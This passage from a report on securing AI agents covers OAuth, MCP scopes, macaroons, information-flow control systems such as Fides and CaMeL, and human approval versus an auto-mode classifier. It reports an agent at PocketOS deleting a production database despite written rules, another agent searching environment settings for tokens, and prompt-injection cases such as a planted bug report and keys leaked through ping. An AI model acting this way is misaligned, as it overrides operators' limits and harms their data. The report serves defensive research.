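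PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it after the event.

### Identifying the agent and its user

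Railway's API treated the request like one from a deployment script. An ordinary API token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Some tokens don't identify a person. According to Railway's documentation on access groups, a workspace token authenticates as the workspace itself, so limits that administrators set for groups of people do not apply to it.

In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that each agent needs its own account, with minimal rights and its own activity log. This would help an operator see which agent did what, but it would not have been enough at PocketOS. The agent there used a token that someone had created for another purpose, and Railway would have accepted that token from anyone.

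*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could give agents stronger identities. Each agent receives exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://example.org/cleanup-agent`, and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. In the stronger versions, the agent's software signs each request with the private key, so a thief who copies the credential but not the key cannot use it. The proposal also allows a simpler format that is still a bearer token, but short-lived.

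Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because they last a long time, are hard to replace and do not identify who is using them. If Crane's token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But short lifetimes do little to restrain an agent that holds a fresh token, since deleting the database took only nine seconds.

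A service also needs to identify the user an agent is acting for. This is usually done through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who lets an online calendar read an itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends the traveller to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The traveller signs in there and approves the request, without giving the calendar their password. The server then gives the calendar an access token whose scopes define what the calendar may do.

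### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and its authorization rules build on OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for it. Suppose Dana's agent uses an MCP server that gives access to a file store. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 release, the exchange would go as follows:

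1. The agent's software requests a file without a token. The server refuses and names the scope required, `files:read`.
2. The software opens a browser, where Dana signs in and approves that scope. Its request to the authorization server names the MCP server that will receive the token.
3. The authorization server issues the token, and the software sends it with every request to the file store.
4. Later, the agent tries to delete a file. The server refuses again and names `files:write`, so the software asks for a new token with both scopes.

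Naming the MCP server in step 2 limits where the token works. Each server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on any token it receives. Without these rules, a dishonest tool provider could take the token from Dana's agent and use it at another service. The rules would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent used a Railway token at Railway.

Starting with `files:read` follows the principle of least privilege, but step 4 only adds scopes. The software requests all its earlier scopes plus the new one, and the specification describes no step for giving up `files:write` when the agent has finished deleting. Like the general mail permission described earlier, `files:write` is also broader than the user's request, and would cover Dana's results as well as the test data.

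If a server doesn't name the scope it needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. Developers are supposed to list only the scopes needed for basic functions, so an agent's starting rights depend on how carefully they choose them.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules for it apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the agent's software should take its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system holds for a running program. An agent that can run commands under the same user account may be able to read those settings. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched such settings for access tokens.

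### Delegation beyond one agent

*AI Identity* (2026) identifies two assumptions in OAuth that agents violate: that a person is present to approve the request, and that authority passes only once, from the user to the program that uses it. When developers apply OAuth to agents without changing it, the agent often reuses the user's token or holds a broad static key. The service then identifies the caller as the user or the key's owner, not the agent.

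Extensions deal with parts of this. One lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one that made it, so an agent in a data centre can send its request to Dana's phone. Another exchanges the user's token for one that shows an agent is acting on the user's behalf. But *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that carries a whole chain of delegation that a service can verify.

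South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent, with optional details such as its known limitations. The third is a delegation token that the user signs. It contains references to the other two, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn the token. If Dana's agent presented all three to a file store, the store could confirm that the agent was acting for Dana and had permission to remove test data until six o'clock.

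The signature proves only that Dana approved the listed rights. South and colleagues recommend having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules about resources, which the user then reviews. The earlier problems with model-written policies and careless approval therefore remain.

For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that the service check every link. If Dana gives an agent the permissions S₁, that agent gives a second one S₂, and the second gives a third S₃, the service must confirm that

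S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

The whole chain needs checking, because a valid signature on the last link is not enough. In the earlier invoice example, the first agent had read-only rights, so this check would have blocked the payment, provided that the second agent had to present the chain and could not use its own separate credential.

These standards are still developing. According to the Model Context Protocol's November roadmap (2026), the protocol's authorization is designed for a person with a browser, and existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. A working group is forming to specify agent identities and narrower rights for sub-agents, and the next release is due on 30 March 2027. The proposal from Kasselman and colleagues became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force in September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. The US National Cybersecurity Center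 of Excellence is still collecting comments on its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the administration's term for AI).

### Macaroons

Under OAuth, a program that wants a narrower token normally has to ask an authorization server for it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Passing on a narrower version of a right is called attenuation. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and the service allows only requests that satisfy all of them.

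The method uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for any message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message or work out the key from the codes.

Suppose a hosting service issues macaroons, and a developer wants an agent to manage domains for one afternoon. The service has a secret root key K and chooses a random identifier N. It computes

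s₀ = HMAC(K, N)

and gives the developer N and s₀. This macaroon has no caveats, so it allows everything in the developer's account.

The developer then adds the caveat c₁, "the operation is adding or removing a domain", using s₀ as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The agent receives N, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. It delegates some of the work to a sub-agent and adds the caveat c₂, "the time is before 18:00":

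s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The sub-agent receives N, c₁, c₂ and s₂, and sends them with each request. The service still has K, so it can compute s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn and compare its s₂ with the one it received. If they match, nobody has altered the list, and the service tests both caveats against the request. A `volumeDelete` request fails the first caveat.

To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would have to present N and c₁ with the code s₁. It has only s₂, and it cannot recover s₁ from s₂ because s₁ was the HMAC key used to compute it. To remove c₁ and keep c₂, it would need to compute HMAC(s₀, c₂), but it doesn't have s₀ either. Rewording a caveat fails for the same reason.

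Adding a caveat is easy because s₂ can serve as the key for the next step. A looser caveat, such as "any operation", would have no effect, since c₁ must still hold. Let A₀ be the set of requests that the original macaroon allows, and let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of requests that satisfy the two caveats. The sub-agent may make only the requests in

A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂

and each further caveat either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

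The guarantee applies only to someone who cannot get an earlier macaroon. If the developer leaves N and s₀ in a configuration file, an agent that finds them can ignore the narrow version, just as the PocketOS agent used a broad token it found on disk. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. A caveat can reduce this risk by restricting use to a particular network address. A third-party caveat requires fresh proof from a separate service, for example that the user is still logged in.

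Only a service that knows the root key can verify a macaroon of this kind. Older systems based on public-key certificates let other parties check a credential too, and can express equally detailed restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over the most flexible of these systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Those advantages matter in practice because cloud services had made little use of the older systems.

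Attenuation prevents rights from growing along the chain, but someone still has to choose the correct caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by their meaning and then issues macaroons to enforce them.

### Keeping credentials with an intermediary

Keeping tokens away from an agent prevents it from leaking or misusing them. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to credentials, because a prompt injection could lead it to reveal them. An intermediary, a separate program that makes requests for the agent, holds the token instead. Some designs use a vault that gives the agent only a handle, a name such as `hosting-account` that is useless anywhere else.

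Suppose an agent at PocketOS needs to remove an old domain. It sends the intermediary a request naming the operation and the domain. The intermediary checks the request against the agent's grant, attaches the real token, sends the request to Railway and returns the result. If the intermediary accepts only domain operations, the agent cannot delete a volume, even though the token covers the whole account. A customer can add this restriction without waiting for the hosting company to offer narrower tokens.

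The benefit depends on what the intermediary checks. An intermediary that attaches the token to any request addressed to Railway would prevent theft of the token, but it would still have sent the `volumeDelete` request. In Miller's terms, the agent would lose its permission to read the token but keep its authority over the database.

Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks that the approval is valid, and carries out the matching operation itself. If Dana approves removing one domain, the agent cannot use that approval to remove another.

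Intermediaries add a step to every request. They also become part of the trusted computing base, because a fault in one could expose the credentials of every agent that uses it. They need rules detailed enough to tell safe requests from dangerous ones for each service. An intermediary also doesn't protect a token if the agent can read another copy of it in a file.

Railway now recommends its own MCP server for agents. Users sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach. The tokens are short-lived and don't need to be stored on disk. The server has a fixed set of tools, so Railway can leave out dangerous operations or hold them for review. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or at the wrong time, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

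### Limits that several agents share

Some restrictions depend on what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the search to two sub-agents and allows each to buy one item. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two items, which exceeds the original agent's limit.

Macaroons would not prevent this. Each sub-agent could carry a caveat limiting it to one item, and both purchases would comply. Neither credential changes when the other sub-agent buys something, so the service or the supervising system has to keep a shared record of purchases.

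The record must also handle requests that arrive at nearly the same time. If the system checks how many items remain and records the purchase later, a second agent can pass the check in between. An atomic reservation combines the check and the recording into one step that no other request can interrupt.

| Step | Separate check and record | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A checks: one item remains | Agent A checks and reserves the item: none remain |
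| 2 | Agent B checks: one item remains | Agent B checks: the system refuses |
| 3 | Agent A buys an item | Agent A buys an item |
| 4 | Agent B buys an item | Agent B reports that it cannot buy |
| Total | Two items | One item |

More generally, let L be the limit for the whole task, U the amount that agents have used, and R the amount they have reserved. The system accepts a new request for the amount q only if

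U + R + q ≤ L

and adds q to R in the same step. When agent A makes its request, 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1, so the system accepts it and R becomes 1. Agent B's request would bring the total to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds the limit. The same rule works for spending, disk space or the number of emails that a group of agents may send.

A simpler alternative is to divide the limit in advance. Two agents with a joint budget of $100 could each receive $50 and would need no shared record. But neither could buy something for $60, and a limit of one item cannot be split.

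### Retries after a timeout

Suppose agent A sends its order and gets no reply. The shop may never have received the order, or it may have completed the purchase but the confirmation got lost. If the agent tries again, it could buy a second item.

The usual solution is to give the operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts. If the shop supports this, it stores the identifier with the first order and does not sell a second item when the same identifier arrives again. Railway's documentation advises developers to repeat a write request only when they have received no successful response, and warns them not to assume that each request takes effect exactly once. Most of Railway's operations name the resource they act on, so repeating a request usually has the same result as sending it once. For example, deleting the same volume twice removes only that volume.

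Agents make retries harder because they don't always repeat the same request. After a timeout, a conventional program resends the same order with the same identifier, but an agent might change the quantity, split the order or go to a different shop. The new request would no longer match the old one, and a different shop would have no way to know about the first order. The supervising system should therefore assign the identifier to the purchase that the user approved, rather than let the model create one for each call.

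The reservation has to remain in place until someone establishes what happened. If the system released it after the timeout, R would fall back to 0 and agent B could buy an item while the first order was still going through. If the order failed, keeping the reservation may block useful work for a while. The system can shorten the wait by checking the original order's status with the shop.

### Taking rights back

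A user may want to withdraw a grant because the task has changed or the agent is misbehaving. Zhou and Zhang point out that how much withdrawing it can achieve depends on how far an operation has gone.

| Stage | Effect of withdrawing the right | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the request | The service refuses it, once it knows of the withdrawal | None |
| The agent has read some data | The agent cannot read more | Control where the existing copy can go |
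| The agent has sent a request and the outcome is unknown | The agent cannot retry | Ask the service to cancel it or report the outcome |
| The service has completed a reversible change | No effect on the change | Undo it, as with Railway's 48-hour delay |
| An outside recipient has received the data | No effect on the recipient's copy | Access control offers none |

Even at the first stage, withdrawal may not take effect at once. If a service accepts any token with a valid signature until it expires, and the tokens last 15 minutes, an agent can keep acting for up to 15 minutes after the user has withdrawn its rights. The service can check a central list at every request instead, but then nothing works when the list is unavailable. Birgisson and colleagues favour very short lifetimes, since macaroons take so little computation that they can be replaced every few seconds, or a third-party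 caveat that requires recent proof from a revocation service.

Withdrawing a right from one agent should also affect any agents it passed that right to. With macaroons, if the service deletes the root key for the identifier N, every macaroon derived from N stops working. This is quick, but an operator who wants to be able to stop only one sub-agent has to add a caveat that refers to that sub-agent's own grant before passing the macaroon on.

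Revoking permission needs more care when an agent works for several people. Suppose Dana and Omar have each authorised the same indexing agent to read the test data, and Dana withdraws permission. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps a graph of who authorised whom and removes only the revoked link. The agent can keep reading the test data as long as an independent path, here from Omar, still supports that right. It should lose access to Dana's results folder, which depended on Dana's authorisation alone.

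## Controlling what happens to data after access is granted

Revoking an agent's permissions does not retrieve data that an outsider has already received, so a system has to control data before it leaves. Permissions that cover single operations are poorly suited to controlling this. Suppose Dana's agent may read the results folder, which contains unpublished measurements, and may email a supplier about faulty sensors. Each permission is reasonable alone, because reading the folder discloses nothing to outsiders and the supplier needs the emails. But an agent with both permissions can email the measurements to the supplier, and each step passes its own check. As Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

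Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop the work. Dana needs a rule that the measurements may go to Omar but not to the supplier, even if the agent has rewritten them as a summary. Information-flow control makes such rules possible by attaching labels to data, carrying the labels along when a program copies or combines the data, and checking them before the data go anywhere. ActPlane's kernel marks do this for processes and files, while the systems below do it for the values and text inside an agent.

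### Labels and the check at release

A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace both to older security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data from recipients who are not allowed to see it, and Biba keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable input.

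*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system developed at Microsoft that labels data by both secrecy and trust. When an agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Mixing secret and public data therefore produces secret data, and mixing trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data.

A more detailed secrecy label lists the permitted readers, and combining data leaves only the readers that all the sources share. If Dana and Omar may read the measurements, and Dana and the accountant may read the budget, a report based on both has the label

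{Dana, Omar} ∩ {Dana, accountant} = {Dana}

Integrity labels can similarly list everyone who might have written to the data, but these lists grow as sources are combined. If Dana and Omar can edit one of the report's sources and the supplier can edit another, all three might have influenced the report.

Fides checks the labels just before a tool call. If a message has the permitted readers S and would go to the recipients R, the secrecy rule is

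R ⊆ S

An email about the measurements may therefore go to Omar but not to the supplier. A separate rule allows actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to act or the action's arguments. The secrecy rule can't replace this one, because deleting a file on an injected instruction discloses nothing.

### A labelled sequence of tool calls

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates the checks in an experimental product version of Fides. An agent sorts bug reports for a public software project. It can read reports and project files, write files, and post public comments. A stranger submits a report containing a false note that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. The note tells the agent to read a credentials file and post its contents as a comment, which the agent may try to do if the model treats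 the note as genuine.

| Step | Label of the new data | Combined label of the context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle the report | trusted, public | trusted, public | – |
| The agent reads the report | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| The agent reads the credentials file | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| The agent tries to post a comment | – | untrusted, private | blocked, because comments accept only public data |

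If the note had contained an instruction to change a project file, the integrity rule would have blocked that call once the agent had read the report. Neither rule requires the model to recognise the attack.

However, the labels have to be right. Microsoft's product treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default. If nobody had labelled the file reader, the credentials would have passed the secrecy check. Microsoft has asked users whether this default should be stricter.

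### Noninterference

A system that tracks every copy of a secret can still reveal it through an agent's actions. Suppose an agent prepares a public announcement before opening a confidential file, and posts it only if the file shows that a project will continue. The announcement contains nothing from the file and keeps its public label, but anyone who knows the agent's rule for posting can learn the decision from whether the announcement appears.

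Noninterference rules this out. Let O(s, p) be everything an outside observer sees when the secret input is s and the public input is p. The system satisfies noninterference if

O(s₁, p) = O(s₂, p)

for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every public input p. In the example, changing the file changes whether the announcement appears, so the condition fails.

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. For any given sequence of steps, secret data must not affect what those steps write publicly, but an observer may still learn something from which steps the agent takes. Costa and colleagues chose this property because noninterference would in effect forbid any call that might write something public after a call that might have read something secret. For example, an agent that had opened one confidential email could no longer post to a public channel.

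The stricter property is achievable in a formal model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents, and Zhou and Zhang note that it has machine-checked proofs of noninterference. Its practical test covered only the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks and attacks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Its policies for those tasks were less strict than those of CaMeL, a system described below.

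### Why labels accumulate in a language model

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value separately. If the program calculates z from x and y, z gets the combined label of x and y, and an unrelated value w keeps its own. But a language model processes its whole context together, so any part of the context may affect any part of the output. The safe assumption is that all of the output depends on all of the context.

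Labels therefore accumulate. If Dana's agent reads an email from a stranger and a page of measurements, everything it writes afterwards counts as both untrusted and secret. It can no longer delete an old test file or write to the supplier about a sensor, even if neither task involves anything it read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, because once all data carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything.

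Researchers have looked for more precise ways to label a model's output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. The new answer needs only their labels, although the other messages may have affected which ones were chosen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each input, testing what changes when an input is removed, or examining the model's internal workings. It still considers label propagation through language models an open problem.

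### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, never shows untrusted data to the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

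A plan to message Bob, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, might look like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Suppose a stranger has posted a message in the channel with an instruction to delete some files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return a value for `address`. The planning model never receives that value, and the program still has the same three steps.

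The stranger could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would then be correct, but the message would go to the wrong person. The tag on `address` records that it came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted source for recipients will block the call. It will also block the call if the posted address is really Bob's, so the user has to supply the address or name a trusted directory.

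CaMeL's planning model must also write its program before it sees any data. The program can contain branches, but the model can't revise it in response to an unexpected result. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that defences such as CaMeL and Fides reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Planning in advance is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate what might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

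A program can check a complete plan before any of it runs. CaMeL checks each call only when it is due. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan against rules about order, such as a rule that a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan lacks the approval, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The method approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

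### Fides

Fides lets the planning model keep choosing one step at a time. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the current context's, Fides stores the data under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also inspect the contents, and the context then takes on their label.

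Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner has to know whether there is a request, but it doesn't have to read the emails. It takes these steps:

1. Read the emails, which Fides stores in a variable.
2. Have the quarantined model answer "yes" or "no" to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. Inspect the answer.
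4. If it is "yes", have the quarantined model extract the meeting details into another variable.
5. Pass that variable to the calendar tool.

The emails can influence the planner only through one yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may accept this, because an answer that small is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

Limiting the size of an answer does not always limit its consequences. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that a single bit may be enough to send an agent down a branch the attacker wants. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a "yes" could release a confidential document. Limiting answer size is therefore adequate only where the user would accept the result of either answer, such as when the worst result is an unwanted calendar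 entry.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The basic agent has no variables, so everything it reads enters its context.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
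| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label accumulation reduced task completion (second row), most clearly for Slack, where it fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Fides recovered much of the loss in three areas but did worse than the basic agent on travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data. The simple average across the four areas is 50% for Fides with label checks and 84% for the unprotected agent.

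Some tasks failed by design, including many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. The reasoning model o1 handled variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 41%.

The zeros in the table depend on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. An operator has no list of attacks to work from and could easily trust a field that an attacker can write to.

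### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, use similar tracking and also split an agent into two parts with separate access rights. The trusted part has the user's rights and sees untrusted data only as identifiers such as `#DATA1`. The untrusted part reads the data itself but has few or no rights.

The system alerts the user before the trusted part uses untrusted data in an operation that the untrusted part could not perform, or follows instructions found in that data. For example, a user might ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. A fake guide could cause the agent to install malware without any hidden instruction, because the user asked the agent to do what the guide says. The alert shows the text, its origin and the intended use.

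With Prompt Flow Integrity, an agent completed 61.9% of AgentDojo tasks without falling to an attack, up from 12.4%, and no attack succeeded. Prompt Flow Integrity produced 1.49 alerts per task, whereas asking about every tool call would have produced 4.11.

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system alerted the user, because the user might refuse. Yan's experiment showed that people often don't refuse. So the result shows that the system detects the attacks, but some might still succeed in use.

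The extra model calls also take time. Tasks on AgentDojo took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent took about three times as long, partly because it kept trying new commands when the untrusted part could not answer a question. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of overhead as a barrier for agents that have to respond quickly.

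### Planning with the labels in view

In CaMeL and Fides, the planning model isn't shown the rules, so it may break them needlessly, for example by inspecting an email it only had to forward. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of Fides that shows the planner the labels and the policy for each tool. Before inspecting a variable, the planner has to give a reason and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

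They also argue that earlier comparisons made flow control look worse than it is. Those comparisons gave the unprotected agent credit for every task it completed, although many real products ask a person before each consequential action. A fairer test counts how many tasks each agent can complete without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the figures were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
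|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 in total, compared with 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%). This is a good argument for label checks where the alternative is asking a person to approve every action. It is weaker for actions that need a person's judgement for other reasons, because a label check can't detect that the agent misunderstood the request.

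Labels also have to last as long as the data. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker has inserted. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. A system that did not keep the labels would treat the account number as its own trusted record, much as the ChatGPT app did with its false memory. SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result.

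In tests with several linked requests, 0.2% of attacks on SPA succeeded. But turning on flow control reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% in these tests, and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information, which a strict integrity rule forbids.

### Declassification and endorsement

Useful systems therefore need exceptions. Declassification lowers the secrecy of some data, as when Dana lets the supplier see one average from the measurements. Endorsement lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, as when Dana confirms that the agent may act on a list of jobs in an email.

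Only someone with the right authority can grant an exception. Dana owns the results, so she can release part of them, subject to her organisation's rules. Omar's permission to read them doesn't entitle him to publish them. Nothing in the data themselves can authorise anyone to release them or treat them as trusted. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. If a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner, the agent can get the partner's address from a trusted directory, but a request in a document to send Bob a copy cannot add Bob to the grant.

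*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authenticating data, for example with a digital signature, shows where the data came from but not that they are safe or correct. A policy might give more trust to documentation signed by a known maintainer, but someone has to authorise that policy first.

Fides can allow declassification when no untrusted data influenced the decision to send. If Dana asks the agent to email an average to the supplier and the agent has read nothing untrusted, an attacker cannot have caused the release. The agent might still attach the wrong file by mistake.

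Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves effort but makes that one decision more important, because any harmful line the user overlooks enters the planner's context as trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each message.

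Seip and colleagues automate some endorsements in SA-CUA, an agent that works through a computer's screen. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. A component that has not seen the post lists the likely names, using only trusted sources such as the planning model's own knowledge. An ordinary program then releases the name in the post to the planner only if it is on that list.

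Asking a second model whether the name looks right would be less safe, because an attacker could choose a name that includes an argument for accepting it. With the comparison, an attacker can make the check fail but cannot get an arbitrary value accepted. The method depends on a trusted source that already lists the possible answers, so it would help little with a new package or a stranger's phone number.

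SA-CUA also hides the screen from the planner, except for regions that its rules mark as trusted. It completed 86.2% of one set of computer tasks, compared with 18.5% for the version of CaMeL adapted to computer use, and no attack succeeded. It assumes that the user has already listed trusted websites and contacts, and that nobody has broken into them.

### Shared services as unplanned channels

Labels can control only the flows that a system tracks. Fides labels stored data as well as messages, so it can track data that passes through a shared folder. If Dana's and Omar's agents both use the folder, writing data to it counts as releasing that data to everyone who can read the folder, and anything an agent reads there may have come from anyone who can write to it.

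Many services store or pass on data even though they don't look like storage or messaging tools. A tool that appears only to read may also send data. For example, a web search sends the query to another company, and Costa and colleagues note that reading a website can change its visitor statistics.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a data leak through Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many network commands but not `ping`, a tool for testing connections. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. In the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a service shared by separate runs undermined their isolation.

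Two runs can communicate through any service if one can change something the other can observe. An operator can give each run its own copy of the service, or let runs read from a shared copy that only a trusted process can update. Separate copies take more storage and lose the benefit of shared caches, and a read-only copy can't supply anything the operator has not already added. With either approach, the runs may still share a processor or network link, and explicit secrecy does not cover what one run can infer from the other's timing.

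## Supervising delegated actions by approval, monitoring and records

Permissions and labels cannot settle every case. A rule may let Dana's agent remove test files, but someone still has to judge whether she wanted a particular file removed. The simplest arrangement is to ask her before each action.

### Approval by users

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

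Many users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had allowed either every command or every use of an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but it doesn't make the remaining decisions easier.

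To compare people with an automatic checker, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that decides whether to allow an action.

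| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. People's blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

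The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands dangerous enough that the right answer was clear. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action blocked more than half of the overreach, which was common enough to give them practice at refusing. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how carefully a developer would guard a production database. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over to real work, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

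Approval also depends on an accurate prompt. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made them describe a different action from the one that would run. Trusted software should therefore build the prompt from the tool call rather than from the agent's description of it.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

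Not every action goes to the classifier. Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

- Claude Code allows reading and searching, along with anything that a narrow rule written by the user permits. It ignores broad rules, such as one for all Python commands, while auto mode is on.
- It allows file edits inside the project folder, because users can review and undo them through version control.
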